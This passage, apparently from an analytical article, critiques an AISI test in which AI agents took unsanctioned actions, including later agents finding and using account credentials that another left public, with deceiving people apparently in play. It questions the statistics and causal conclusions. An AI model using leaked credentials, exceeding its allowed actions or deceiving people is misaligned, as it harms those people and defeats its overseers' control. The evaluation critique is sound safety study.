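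Even the runs were not fully independent. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that one agent left account credentials in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. The Wilson interval does not account for this dependence, or for the possibility that the behaviour's rate might differ on other challenges.

The causes are less certain than the behaviour. AISI named several contributing factors, including open internet access, instructions that did not forbid deceiving people, and a task that was almost impossible to complete. If these factors applied to all 122 runs, comparing the ten runs with the other 112 cannot show which factors mattered. To find out, AISI would have to change them one at a time in new runs, with safeguards that keep the agents away from real people.
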